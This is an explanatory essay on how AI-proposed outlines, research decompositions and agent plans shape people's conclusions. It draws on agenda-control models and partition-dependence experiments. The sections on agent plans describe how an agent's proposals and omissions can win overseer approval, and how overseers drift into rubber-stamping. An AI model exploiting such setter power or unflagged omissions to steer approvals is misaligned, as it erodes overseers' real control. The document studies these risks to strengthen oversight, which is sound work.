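# How AI-Proposed Outlines, Task Breakdowns and Plans Shape Human Decisions

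## What AI-proposed structures are and what framing power means

Most work that people write or plan has a structure, meaning the parts it contains and how they are grouped and ordered, as distinct from the wording within each part. The person doing the work used to supply this structure, but now an AI system often proposes one first and the person edits it. It is not obvious how much this matters. Anyone can delete a heading, but people tend to work with what is in front of them, and few look for headings that the AI left out.

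An outline is the structure of a text. Someone who has to report on a year of customer complaints asks a chatbot where to start and gets four headings: overview, complaints by product, response times, recommendations. Office software has made AI-written outlines a routine step. Microsoft's *Create a new presentation with Copilot in PowerPoint* describes a process in which the Copilot assistant writes an outline and the user refines it by chat before Copilot makes the slides.

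A decomposition divides a question or task into smaller parts that someone can answer or do separately. For example, an AI research tool might split the question of whether remote work lowers productivity into output per hour, hours worked and staff turnover, and search on each. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes how Gemini writes a research plan that the user can edit before the research starts. Google calls the result a plan, but any list of sub-questions is a decomposition. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, the version for developers returns a plan for review only if the developer turns that setting on.

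A plan, more narrowly, is an ordered list of steps that an AI agent proposes to carry out. An agent here is an AI system that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. If a programmer asks for a faster web page, the agent might propose to measure load times, compress the images, cache the database results and then run the tests. Coding tools such as Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent writes a plan and normally waits for approval before changing any code. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the programmer can approve the plan, ask for changes or rewrite it directly.

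### One memo, two outlines

For example, the manager of a forty-person office might have to write a memo on whether to replace invoicing software that crashes every week. The manager has a folder with the crash log, staff complaints, price lists from three vendors and a contractor's quote for fixing the fault. An AI assistant might propose an outline that covers which vendor to choose, the migration timeline and the risks (the "vendor outline"). On another day, the same assistant might propose one that covers keeping, repairing or replacing the software (the "options outline"). Neither outline contains anything false, and the evidence in the folder is the same in both cases.

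The manager may freely make two kinds of edits to either one. A content edit changes something within an existing part, for example by rewording a paragraph or altering one step. A structural edit changes which parts exist, how they are grouped, or what order they come in.

| Conclusion | Vendor outline | Options outline | Edit that recovers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy from vendor B | Easy: it fills the first heading | Awkward: all three vendors share the "replace" part | Content edit: compare vendors inside "replace" |
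| Replace, but after the busy season | Easy: it belongs under the timeline | Awkward: timing has no part of its own | Content edit: a paragraph on timing inside "replace" |
| Keep the software and live with the crashes | Awkward: it can surface only as a doubt under "risks" | Easy | Structural edit: a new first part on whether to replace at all |
| Pay the contractor to repair it | Invisible | Easy | Structural edit: the same new first part |
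| Stop invoicing in-house and hire a bookkeeping firm | Invisible | Invisible | Structural edit in either outline: a new part for alternatives to owning software |

The outline with the heading "which vendor" leaves out the option of repair. Adding a heading above it, such as "do we need to replace it?", takes ten seconds, and everything below, including the choice of vendor, then depends on the answer. Noticing that repair is missing is harder, because the only reminder is the contractor's quote in the folder. The options outline also leaves something out, as the bookkeeping firm shows, so it is not a neutral baseline either.

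British officials would have trouble submitting the vendor outline because *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising proposals that use public money, requires "business as usual" on every shortlist, even if it fails the proposal's objectives. The shortlist should typically also include a "do minimum" option that meets the objectives and goes no further. The guidance lists refurbishing an existing asset as one example of an option to consider. It also recommends stating objectives as outcomes (for the office, invoices that go out on time) rather than outputs, such as replacing a piece of technology, since several outputs may deliver the same outcome. But it allows output objectives where a higher-level programme has already established the need. The vendor outline is therefore the right one if head office has settled on replacement, but it is a problem if that question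 is still open, because it treats replacement as already decided.

Real AI outlines have similar gaps. In *Outlining Ideas Is a Writing Process Unworthy of Practice*, a chapter that opposes the view in its title, Johnson (2026) argues that an outline "isn't simply structure; it sets the agenda". Johnson, who teaches composition, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to outline a paper on Donald Trump "expanding the U.S.-Mexico border". The outlines centred on US government policy and left out the perspective of Mexico's population. One heading from Claude, "Increasing surveillance and enforcement along the border", left out who was watching and who was being watched. This evidence comes from one prompt that was already about a US president's policy, so the chatbots may only have followed the question. Johnson also did not test what students went on to conclude.

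### Framing power

Finding out whether such gaps change conclusions takes a comparison. Give two groups of people the same information and the same freedom to edit, start them from different structures, and see where they end up. Framing power is the difference in their final conclusions. For a conclusion *c* and two starting structures *s*₁ and *s*₂, with random assignment to the groups,

framing power = P(*c* | *s*₁) − P(*c* | *s*₂)

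In an invented example, 70 of 100 managers who start from the vendor outline recommend buying new software, compared with 45 of 100 who start from the options outline. The framing power on that recommendation is 25 percentage points. We can't tell from this figure which outline made the difference unless the experiment includes a third group that starts from a blank page. If 68 of 100 people in that group recommend buying, the vendor outline had little effect and the options outline accounts for nearly all of the gap.

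Equal information is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the heading "repair" is itself new information to a manager who had never thought of repair. Everyday AI outlines routinely combine structure and new information in this way. The example puts the contractor's quote in the folder so that both groups can read about repair there. Otherwise, the experiment would mix the effect of structure with the effect of new information.

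The term "framing power" borrows from older research on framing. In *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that preferences shift predictably, and sometimes reverse, when the same problem is described differently. The later *Equivalence and emphasis frames* distinguishes equivalence frames, which present logically equivalent information in different ways, from emphasis frames, which focus on different aspects of the same issue. The two memo outlines are closer to emphasis frames, but they differ from most frames in that the recipient can rewrite them.

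### Why heavy editing proves little

The amount a person changes an AI's draft does not measure the AI's framing power. A manager can rewrite nine tenths of the draft, including every sentence under "which vendor", pick a different vendor and halve the timeline, yet still hand in a memo about which product to buy. Measuring framing power requires comparing that memo with the one the same manager would have written from a different start, and counting changes between the first and last drafts can't provide that comparison. An untouched outline doesn't prove influence either, since the manager may have wanted exactly that outline. An edit to the content also sometimes changes the framing, as when a paragraph under "risks" argues that the whole purchase is a mistake.

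Still, people do seem to edit content first. In *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, Sommers (1980) studied twenty first-year students and twenty journalists, editors and academics, who each wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers sorted the changes by operation (deletion, substitution, addition, reordering) and by level, from single words to whole themes. The students mostly swapped words. Many sensed a deeper fault ("I knew something larger was wrong") but had no method for reordering their reasoning. They had also written their thesis statements before working out what they thought, which restricted how their ideas could develop. The experienced writers described revision as a search for the shape of the argument, although even they made more changes to sentences than at any other level. The study suggests that an early structure can stick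 even when writers made it themselves, without AI, though a case study of forty writers cannot show how large the effect is.

Recent keystroke data are consistent with this. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 869 logs of people revising computer science abstracts, some written by humans and some by AI. The AI abstracts started out stronger on sentence-level measures and weaker on coherence across the whole text. These differences remained after editors had made about 300 edit actions per abstract.

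Restructuring made up 19% of the bursts of editing. Da Silva and colleagues define it as a mix of insertions, deletions and substitutions over a wider stretch of text. A thoroughly reworked sentence therefore qualifies, so edits that change how the text is organized are probably rarer. Among editors with a master's degree or higher, restructuring of AI abstracts was about 16 percentage points lower when they knew that AI had written the text, while substitution, or swapping phrases, was about 19 points higher.

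These findings do not measure framing power. Abstracts are short, and the AI and human versions differed in wording throughout. Editors also had little reason to change the message, because they earned rewards when reviewers accepted their versions as faithful to the original. But if a draft can keep its character after 300 edits, the number of edits is a poor measure of the editor's independence from the draft.

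### Effects that look similar

Persuasion by argument relies on reasons. The vendor outline gives none for replacing the software, so it contains no claim that the manager could dispute. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to stay close to a starting value or proposal. For example, the manager might settle on seven months for the migration when the AI's draft has six, but would have settled on ten if the draft had twelve. This can happen inside any structure. Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's recommendation, as when the manager picks vendor B because the assistant ranked it first, although the price list in the folder shows that vendor C costs less.

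Anchoring, automation bias and framing power overlap in practice. The first two are habits of judgment, while framing power is a measured difference in outcomes, and either habit may partly explain why a proposed outline survives editing. Experimenters can partly separate the three by changing one feature of an outline at a time. Changing the label from "written by AI" to "written by a colleague" tests for automation bias, changing the number of months tests for anchoring, and changing the headings but not the facts tests for framing power.

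### What a supplied structure is good for

A supplied structure can influence writers without harming them, and its plainest benefit is saved effort. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers for *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*. They found that writers delegate more when time is short. Academics and others who care mainly about content wanted the most control over planning, which covers generating ideas, organizing them and setting goals. Yet one of the writers let ChatGPT organize the ideas and still regarded the logical flow as their own. The writer may well be right, but the feeling is weak evidence about framing power because the writer never sees the essay that another outline would have produced.

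A structure can also remind people of things they would have forgotten. The UK government warns that officials are often tempted to skip the search for options and go straight to detailed costs and benefits. It supplies a standard shortlist to prevent this, which is a deliberate use of framing power. Despite the objections to outsourcing outlines, Johnson recommends that students write their own first, then ask an AI for one and compare the two for subtopics they missed. The office manager could do the same in five minutes. If the manager no longer stood by the memo after seeing both outlines, that would be a better sign of harm than influence alone.

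### The kinds of evidence

Very few studies vary only the structure, so most of the evidence is indirect. In formal models, the AI is an agenda setter, which decides what options a decision maker sees and in what order. These models can show how far such control reaches under stated assumptions, but not how well those assumptions describe real people. Experiments on breakdowns come closer to the definition of framing power because the experimenter can change the categories while keeping the facts the same, but people rather than AI wrote those breakdowns. Some of these experiments test partition dependence, the tendency of people's probability judgments to change with how the possibilities are divided into categories.

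In co-writing experiments, such as the one in *Reactive Writers* (2026), the AI's suggestions usually combine content and structure. Studies in which the AI supplies only an outline or key points come closer to separating the two. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), the AI influenced people's text most when they received a complete answer and less when they received a scaffolded outline, which hints that content matters more. Comparisons across many AI-assisted texts can detect homogenization, a growing likeness among texts or ideas from different people, but two similar essays may share an outline or only a vocabulary.

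Experiments on agents' plans make people overseers, responsible for approving, correcting or stopping an AI system's work. In these experiments, it is easier to test whether an overseer catches a bad step than whether they notice a missing one. The same difficulty arises when an overseer judges a model's finished work using a breakdown the model chose. Surveys and usage records cover far more people and can show how often workers approve or change a plan, but not what those workers would have decided if given a different plan.

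## Formal models of agenda control and plan approval

Economists and political scientists studied agenda control long before AI systems wrote plans. Their models concern legislatures, school budgets and companies, but much of the reasoning also applies to an overseer who approves an AI's plan. A proposer can gain influence by choosing the order in which options are compared, by making an offer that others can only accept or reject, or by knowing more than the person in charge. The first is purely a matter of structure, the second is mostly a matter of content, and the third is neither.

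### The order of comparison

Suppose three managers must choose between vendors A, B and C. One ranks them A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the last C over A over B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the managers vote on one pair and then put the winner up against the remaining vendor, the choice of the first pair determines which vendor wins.

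| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The vendor left out of the first vote always wins. Agenda control also matters in real votes. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a flying club's vote on which aircraft to own.

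A single person's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose a manager gives three criteria equal weight and prefers whichever vendor wins on more of them. The vendors rank A, B, C on reliability, B, C, A on ease of migration and C, A, B on price. A then beats B on reliability and price, B beats C on reliability and migration, and C beats A on migration and price. If an AI assistant's report compares A with C first and then the winner with B, the manager ends up with B. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, builds the same cycle for someone who compares three universities on research, teaching and external impact, and argues that such preferences can be quite reasonable.

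Cycles can also arise under rules that don't count criteria. Bar-Hillel and Margalit, in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (1988), describe a rule that Amos Tversky tested in 1969. A manager using such a rule might choose the more reliable product, unless the reliability scores are less than three points apart, and then choose the cheaper one. Suppose three products score 95, 97 and 99, and the more reliable ones cost more. The manager prefers the 95 to the 97 and the 97 to the 99, because each is cheaper and the gap is only two points, but prefers the 99 to the 95, because that gap is four points.

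It is less clear how often people choose this way. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report an informal experiment from 1954 in which Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, all in the direction that would result from counting criteria. The other 45 ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them in order of intelligence. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, found that cycles can be the most common pattern, but they had designed their lotteries to produce them. Cycles are probably less common in ordinary purchases.

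Without a cycle, the order of comparisons does not affect the choice. Anesi and Yu (2025) explain in *No Way Out* the classical result that no change of agenda can alter a majority's choice if and only if one option beats every other in a pairwise vote. A lone reviewer can avoid cycles by scoring each option separately, which guarantees a consistent ranking, although Bar-Hillel and Margalit warn that a single score can hide a real conflict between criteria. Reopening rejected options is another remedy, but the process may never end. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) point out in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* that cycles can leave people with more than two options unable to choose, whereas a fixed order at least produces a decision.

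Committee members who anticipate later votes can still end up with a policy they all like less than the one they started with. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analyse a chair who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their example, policy z is in force and the chair prefers w, then x, then y, then z. Three voters rank the policies, from best to worst, z-w-x-y, x-y-z-w and y-z-w-x. The chair proposes y, then x, then w. All three proposals pass, so w replaces z even though every voter prefers z.

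The voters foresee this and still agree. If they reject y in the first round, the chair has two rounds left, which is enough to get x, and two of the three voters prefer w to x. The result requires a limited number of rounds and majority preferences that let the chair keep offering improvements. It doesn't apply to a single overseer with a consistent ranking, who can keep z by rejecting every proposal.

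### The setter model

A proposer can also gain power from a single offer, without any cycle. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers officials such as school superintendents, who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law sets in advance. The official is the agenda setter and wants the largest budget that will pass.

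Imagine an AI agent that proposes to rewrite some of the modules in a company's website. The overseer would like it to rewrite 5, and rejection means that it rewrites 0. If the overseer's dissatisfaction is the distance from 5, a plan to rewrite 9 modules is 4 away from the ideal, while rejection is 5 away. The overseer accepts 9. With an ideal point *x* and a lower fallback *q*, the overseer will accept anything up to

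2*x* − *q*

which is 10 here (assuming that ties go to the proposal). If the fallback were 3 modules, the limit would drop to 7. With a fallback of 5, the agent could get nothing beyond 5.

A bad fallback therefore helps the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. They also conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without voter approval, because rejecting a proposal then no longer means zero spending. By the same logic, an overseer who lets an agent rewrite 3 modules without approval is in a stronger position to refuse a plan to rewrite 9.

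All this depends on the overseer being able only to accept or reject the plan. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, no rival proposals and a setter who knows exactly what voters want. Rosenthal later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Coding tools relax the most important restriction, since a programmer in plan mode can rewrite the plan. The setter loses its advantage if the overseer can change 9 to 5.

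But the overseer can only correct what they notice. Suppose the plan also stores copies of product prices to make pages load faster, so customers may see prices that are 9 minutes out of date. The overseer would want 5 minutes at most, but the plan doesn't mention the delay, so they don't consider it. They cut 4 modules to reach the 5 they want, but customers may still see prices 4 minutes older than the overseer would accept. The age of the prices is a second dimension added to Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which voters see everything relevant to their choice.

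A step called "decide how old prices may get" would fix this. As with the contractor's quote in the invoicing example, omitting it counts as framing power only if the overseer already had the relevant information, perhaps in the company's documentation, and would have acted on it had the plan included the step.

### Formal and real authority

Overseers may also leave a plan alone because checking it takes too much work. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. The superior can overrule the recommendation but must spend effort to learn whether a better project exists. A superior who learns nothing "rubber-stamps" the proposal, because a project chosen blindly could be much worse.

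The superior's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is the value of the superior's favourite project, *E* is the chance that the superior's own investigation succeeds, and *e* is the chance that the subordinate's does. The subordinate's favourite project is worth *αB* to the superior on average, so the congruence parameter *α* measures how well their interests match. The last term, *g*(*E*), is the superior's cost of investigating.

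In an invented example, *B* is 100, *e* is 0.9 and the cost of investigating is 50*E*². The superior does best by setting *E* to 1 − *αe*, which is 0.46 when *α* is 0.6. The superior then picks the project in 46% of cases and rubber-stamps a proposal in 49%. In the remaining 5%, neither side learns anything and no project goes ahead. The table shows what happens if the cost of investigating doubles or interests match more closely, with *e* held fixed.

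| Situation | Superior decides | Subordinate's proposal decides |
|---|---|---|
| Interests match moderately (*α* = 0.6) | 46% | 49% |
| The same, but checking costs twice as much | 23% | 69% |
| Interests match closely (*α* = 0.95) | 15% | 77% |

Trust and overload both shift real authority to the subordinate, and Aghion and Tirole show that urgency does too. The superior defers to make the best use of limited time, which is often the right choice when the subordinate is well informed, so the shift doesn't require laziness or automation bias.

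Several recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the overload problem by asking how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and genuinely override the recommendation. These papers make theoretical arguments and do not measure how often overseers defer.

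Two features of the model fit AI plans badly. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in superiors who rarely interfere, because subordinates then work harder to find good projects. An AI agent's effort probably doesn't depend on how often its user overrules it, so this reason not to interfere mostly disappears. The second mismatch matters more for framing power. In the model, a successful investigation reveals the value of every possible project, including those the subordinate never mentioned, but a programmer who spends an hour checking a plan mostly learns about that plan. The model may therefore overstate how well checking protects against a narrow proposal.

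### An illustration of editing costs

Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who lets work begin and can reverse it later at a cost. The superior intervenes only if the gain is larger than that cost. The following illustration, which is not an empirical result, applies the same rule to editing. A reviewer restructures a draft only if

*pG* > *c*

where *G* is the true gain from a better structure, *p* is the share of that gain the reviewer can see, and *c* is the cost of rebuilding.

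Suppose a better outline for the invoicing memo would save the office the equivalent of five hours of work, and rebuilding the memo would take three, so the manager should rebuild it. If the manager sees only the vendor outline, they might vaguely sense that something is missing and estimate the gain at two hours, which makes it sensible to leave the memo alone. If they also saw the options outline, they might recognize the full five-hour gain and rebuild the memo.

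Changing a structure takes longer as work proceeds. Changing four bare headings takes a minute, but changing them after someone has written twelve pages underneath can take a day. This favours reviewing a structure before the AI fills it in, as plan mode allows. AI can also make late changes faster by rewriting all twelve pages on request. If *c* falls from three hours to half an hour, the manager needs to see only a tenth of the gain to act. A manager who sees none of the gain won't act, however little time the change takes. Reviewers can also overestimate what a new structure would bring, and faster rewriting then leads to pointless reorganization.

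### A proposer with no aims of its own

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter wants a bigger budget, and in Aghion and Tirole's, the subordinate has favourite projects. People disagree about whether AI systems have aims in this sense. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) puts language models in the agenda setter's role, where they make one final offer and a fallback applies if it is rejected, but the experimenters instructed them to maximize the payoff of the group they represented. The experiment therefore tests how models use agenda power once they are given an aim. An AI agent can also serve someone else's aims, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* anticipates agents that work for other people or organizations and whose objectives are unknown.

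In the setter model, a setter whose aims don't conflict with the overseer's causes no distortion on the dimension the model covers. Romer and Rosenthal note that a setter who could pass more than its own ideal will propose that ideal. An agent that shares the overseer's ideal of 5 modules therefore proposes 5, even though it could get 9 approved. In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is likewise harmless when the subordinate knows the options and its interests match the superior's perfectly. But an AI that wants only to help may still guess wrong about what its user wants, and the resulting plan can be as far off as a selfish one.

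The order of comparison can change the outcome even when nobody intends it to. In the vendor cycle, the first pair determines the winner, whether the chair picks it strategically or by coin toss. Omissions can also change the conclusion without any intent to steer. An agent may leave out the age of stored prices simply because such plans usually do. Random omissions might cancel out over many plans, but a habit of one widely used AI system would push many users the same way.

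One response is for overseers to state what matters before the AI proposes anything. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes such an agenda, which includes values and norms for the agent to follow and triggers, such as novelty or high stakes, for handing control back to a human. Overseers can list only the considerations they can articulate at that stage, so someone who hasn't thought of outdated prices won't list them. A general trigger for anything that affects what customers pay might still catch the problem.

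### Asking for another plan

Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to "barriers to entry" for rival proposals, and AI lowers those barriers a great deal. Suppose the overseer expects a second plan to rewrite 6 modules, one more than the ideal 5, and counts the wait for it as another half module of dissatisfaction. Rejecting the first plan now means 1.5 modules of dissatisfaction rather than 5, so the overseer will accept only plans that rewrite between 3.5 and 6.5 modules and will reject the plan to rewrite 9.

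More rounds don't always weaken a proposer, though. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), Romer and Rosenthal extend their model to a sequence of elections and discuss how a setter can exploit them. Ali and colleagues find that a chair prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single round or an open-ended process. Earlier work they cite shows that unlimited reconsideration severely constrains the chair, while a deadline can restore the chair's power. A committee that has time for three AI proposals before a meeting is therefore not necessarily safer than one that sees only one.

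Extra plans also have to differ on the points that matter to the overseer. If the agent offers versions with 4, 6 and 7 modules that all leave out the age of stored prices, the overseer can choose the number of modules but not how the plan handles prices. Checking extra plans takes time, so an overloaded overseer who requests eight may rubber-stamp whichever one the agent recommends. Asking for "a plan that stores no prices" takes no more effort than asking for "another plan" and would expose the omission, but only an overseer who already doubted stored prices would think to ask for it.

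## Experiments on problem breakdowns written by people

How much an omission matters depends on how readily people notice it. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, using breakdowns written by people.

### A car that won't start

A fault tree lists the things that could go wrong with a system and sorts them into branches. Engineers use them to estimate how likely a reactor or an aircraft is to fail. In *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches, with examples under each, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some participants divided 100 imaginary failures among these branches, and others did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. The table gives the average answers of two groups of students.

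| Branch | Full tree | Shortened tree |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge too low | 26 | 43 |
| Faulty starting system | 20 | removed |
| Faulty fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Faulty ignition system | 14 | removed |
| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 |
| Mischief or vandalism | 5 | removed |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 of every 100 failures to the three branches that the shortened tree left out. Leaving starter motors off a diagram doesn't change how often they fail, so students who saw the shortened tree should have added all 39 to "all other problems", for a total of 47. They put 14 there and assigned the other 33 to the branches still shown, with the battery gaining the most.

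But removing a branch also removes information. A student who knew little about cars may have learned from the full tree that starting systems can fail. Fischhoff and colleagues avoided this problem in a further test that varied only the structure. They presented the same causes as either one branch or two, and people gave the causes more weight when they came as two. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects. If the same holds for outlines, an AI will shift a reader's sense of what matters more by giving "staff resistance" two headings and "cost" one than by adding bullet points under "staff resistance".

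Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low share that people give to "all other problems". People may fail to think of causes that aren't listed (availability). They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and count a worn ignition switch as a battery problem because the tree shows no better branch (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have listed the main causes (credibility). This trust is often reasonable. If an AI usually lists the most common causes of a fault, a reader is right to think that the unlisted ones are rare, and is wrong only in the unusual case where the list omits a common cause.

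### The pull toward equal shares

The effect of fault trees on judgment is one case of partition dependence, in which probability judgments depend on the categories people are given. A change of wording alone can produce it. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) illustrates this with two questions about next week's weather. The question of whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so someone who knows nothing about the forecast may start from a probability of 1/2. The question of whether the hottest day will be Sunday is about the same event but suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so the same person may start from 1/7.

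Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, propose that people begin by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the result as a weighted mix, which for a single category can be written as

*p* = *w*/*n* + (1 − *w*)*s*

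where *p* is the probability that the person states, *n* is the number of categories, *s* is the person's own support for the event, and *w* is the strength of the pull toward equal shares, from 0 (none) to 1 (total).

Suppose an engineer investigating a website outage would put the chance of a database fault at 20% based on the evidence alone. Let *w* be 0.5. If the incident report has two categories, "database" and "everything else", the engineer will state 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. If it has five categories, including "database", the engineer will state 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. The second answer matches the engineer's own view only because an equal share of five is also 20%. With ten categories the answer would drop to 0.15, so a finer breakdown isn't always more accurate.

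The formula also reproduces the split-branch result. If the report splits "database" into "database software" and "database hardware", making six categories, each new category gets its own equal share. Together they receive 2 × 0.5/6 + 0.10, or about 0.27, compared with 0.20 as a single category.

As long as *w* stays the same, moving from *n*₁ to *n*₂ categories changes the answer by *w*(1/*n*₁ − 1/*n*₂), regardless of the person's own support. An engineer with strong evidence against the database therefore shifts by as many percentage points as one with strong evidence for it. A low *w* keeps the shift small for both.

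People who know more should have a lower *w*. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* treats equal shares as a starting belief that counts for less as people draw on more examples. In a simple version, a person starts as if they had already seen one case of each of the *n* categories and then recalls *N* real ones, so *w* is *n*/(*n* + *N*). With five categories, an engineer who can recall five outages has a *w* of 0.5, and one who can recall 45 has a *w* of 0.1. On this view, the pull toward equal shares is reasonable, since they are a fair guess for someone who knows nothing. But the guess depends on the list of categories, which somebody else may have drawn up for reasons unrelated to probability.

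### The replication

The 2003 experiments were small. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of them, which had between 42 and 144 participants each, with 603 Americans online. It was a registered report, which means reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected any data. Half of the participants read wordings that suggested two possibilities, and half read wordings that suggested many. Both groups received the same information about each event, so the tests varied only the structure.

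| Event | Equal share, two-way / many-way wording | Mean answer, two-way / many-way wording | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 32% / 27% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a lacrosse scoring title (seven teams) | 50% / 14% | 28% / 25% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 stocks | 50% / 3% | 20% / 18% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% / 71% | 57% / 67% | 0.47 |
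| An applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 60% / 48% | 0.31 |

The weekday question is a useful check because five of the seven days are weekdays, so the many-way wording should raise the answer, and it did. The effect also appeared clearly for the hottest day and the job offer. The evidence was mixed for lacrosse, where one of the two main statistical tests supported the effect, and the IBM shares showed no effect. Most effects were weaker than in the original 2003 study, and only the job offer effect matched it in size.

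Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful. Their plan defined success as support in at least three of the four studies. One study contained three of the questions in the table (Sunday, lacrosse and IBM), and they decided only after seeing the data that two out of three would count as support. Had they required all three, only two of the four studies would have counted as support, a result their plan classed as mixed.

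The last column of the table divides the gap between the mean answers by the gap between the equal shares, which gives *w* if everyone adopts the categories that the wording suggests. Many participants did not, and a third of those who read the two-way question about Sunday still gave an answer close to 1/7. The true *w* may therefore be higher than these figures, and readers are probably less likely to substitute their own categories when an outline prints its categories on the page. Even so, the values are mostly well below the 0.5 of the outage example, and they vary too much for a single *w* to fit every task.

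The job offer case comes closest to a decision people make at work. All participants knew the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and all read the same excerpt from a letter describing the applicant as cheerful, bright and hardworking but somewhat set in her ways. Wording still changed the mean estimate by 12 percentage points. Both groups' estimates were also far above an average applicant's 10% chance, so the choice of categories was not their largest error.

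Two safeguards that a reviewer might try did little to reduce the influence of the categories. Ding and Feldman asked people for both the chance that each event would happen and the chance that it would not. The two answers generally added up to 100%, yet the categories still influenced them, so estimates can be consistent and still depend on who drew up the list. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people could give a range instead of a single number, but their ranges also shifted with the categories.

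### From estimates to choices

Framing power concerns what people finally conclude, which a shift in a probability estimate may not change. Fox and Rottenstreich also tested a choice between $10 for certain and a gamble that paid $50 if a particular company's share price rose more that day than any other in a group of 30. In 2003, 23% of participants took the gamble when the wording suggested two possibilities and 11% when it suggested 30. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, a difference that was not reliable and ran in the opposite direction.

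This failure is weaker evidence about choices in general than it seems. The gamble used the same stock-market event for which the wording hadn't changed the estimates either. It pays off on average only if the chance of winning is above 20%, and the median estimates were 10% with one wording and 5% with the other, so the difference gave participants no reason to choose differently. The replication also paid everyone a flat fee, whereas in 2003 some participants, picked at random, received what they had chosen.

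Other experiments have found that the way options are grouped affects people's choices. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) reports that people tended to spread money and other goods across whatever groups they saw. People choosing from four types of candy in three bowls spread their choices over the bowls as well as the types. A manager using an AI's outline to divide a training budget might likewise give technical courses half of the money if they are one of two headings, but a quarter if they are one of four.

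Replication results are mixed here too. Ding and Feldman report that one team repeated the candy study with children and adults and found no effect, while Feldman and another colleague repeated several of the 2005 experiments and found mostly very large effects. They also describe a hiring study in which people, including experienced human resources staff, picked a more diverse set of applicants when the list grouped them by gender, nationality or university. Since the applicants were the same, this study is about as close as the older research comes to measuring how much a set of headings can sway a choice.

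Money and competition do not always remove the effect. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found it in laboratory prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event occurs. They also saw signs of it in data from real markets, including contracts on economic statistics and, according to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, nine years of horse racing. Nobody randomly assigned the categories in the real markets, so other explanations are possible there. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that a specialized theory might explain any one of their four studies, but argue that none explains all four.

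### Expertise and warnings

Fischhoff and colleagues also gave the car problem to experienced mechanics. The mechanics did better than the students, but with the shortened tree their figure for "all other problems" was still only about half what it should have been. Their knowledge of how cars fail evidently did not ensure that they noticed what the tree left out. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully.

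Fox and Clemen likewise found that the tendency to assign equal shares weakens as people know more about the subject. But it still affected leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes drawing up such categories for others. Fox, Ratner and Lieb found weaker effects among people who already knew what they liked, so firm preferences seem to help as well. These findings suggest that a proposed structure has the most influence on people who are new to a topic, who also have the most reason to ask an AI for an outline.

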